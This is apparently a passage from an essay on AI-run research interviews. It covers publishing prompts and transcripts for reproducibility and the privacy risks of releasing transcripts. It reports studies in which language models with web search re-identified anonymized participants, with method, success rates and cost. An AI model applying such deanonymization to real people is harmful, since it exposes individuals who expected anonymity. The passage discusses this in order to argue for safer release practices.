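Few projects publish everything. Anthropic released the transcripts and research goals from its pilot, but Cotter and colleagues complain that it did not specify the prompts behind the follow-up questions. Ivey and colleagues published their prompts and code but kept the transcripts private because the interviews covered sensitive subjects. Su and colleagues published their interview prompt and, with participants' consent, the transcripts. They used DeepSeek-R1 for their first 20 interviews. DeepSeek later withdrew the model from its online service, but others can still run it because DeepSeek had already released it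 openly.

Researchers can keep a copy of an open model whatever the company does later, which is one reason Gårdhus and colleagues designed AInterviewer to run on such models. A later team can then run new interviews with the same model, though its replies won't be identical because they are partly random. The drawback is that the best interviewer available may be a commercial model that the company will one day retire.

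Linking each claim in a report to quotations lets readers check it without repeating the study. If a report says that workers want independence, a reader can click through to what they said. The link should include the question that came before the answer. In the published SparkMe interview, the legal professional talks about a "stress test", but only the preceding message shows that the interviewer had just used the phrase. Links also need to cover everyone in a category, because a researcher can find a few good quotations even for a weak claim.

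### The privacy cost

Publishing interview transcripts can reveal who the participants are. In December 2025, one day after Anthropic released its pilot interviews, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the company that she could identify some of the participants. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes her method. She used a language model to pick out the 24 of 125 transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work. A second model with web search then looked for publications that matched their descriptions. It found the specific work in six cases, which Li checked by hand. Some of these works were single-author theses, which identified the participant. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

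In several cases, the identifying details came out only because the interviewer asked follow-up questions. Such questions are supposed to make adaptive interviews more informative, but they also make the interviews harder to anonymize. Some scientists had criticized colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, which they might not have done under their own names.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to release their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called removing some details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that people may still have expected anonymity. In the general workforce interviews, the interviewer promised that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

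Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) later checked all 1,250 transcripts and found likely matches for 43 people, or 3.4 percent. They counted a match only if at least three of four searches identified the same person, but they had no participant list to confirm the names. The rate was higher for scientists than for the other groups. If the overall rate were the same for Anthropic's December study, publishing those transcripts would expose nearly 2,800 people. The rate could be quite different, though, because those interviews were about hopes for AI rather than research projects.

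Models can still identify people after their names are removed from interviews. Wen and Li created artificial interviews based on public information about 822 real people, so that they knew the correct identities. They masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified, and at least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of the sample. Replacing details with false ones worked better, halving the models' average accuracy, but it would make the transcripts less useful for studying values. If an editor changes the worker's early shift to a night shift and her children to an elderly father, the remark about picking up the children no longer makes sense.

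Releasing only the interviewer's messages would not be safe either, because its paraphrases repeat what people said. A better compromise is to publish the prompts, the category definitions and the results of each test, and let outside researchers see the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. Participants could read their own transcript first and remove passages, ideally after someone had shown them what a web search could find. Outsiders who cannot see the text could still submit their own coding instructions for the company to run and get back the percentages. This would show whether different instructions change the result, but only someone who reads the interviews is likely to notice a missing category.
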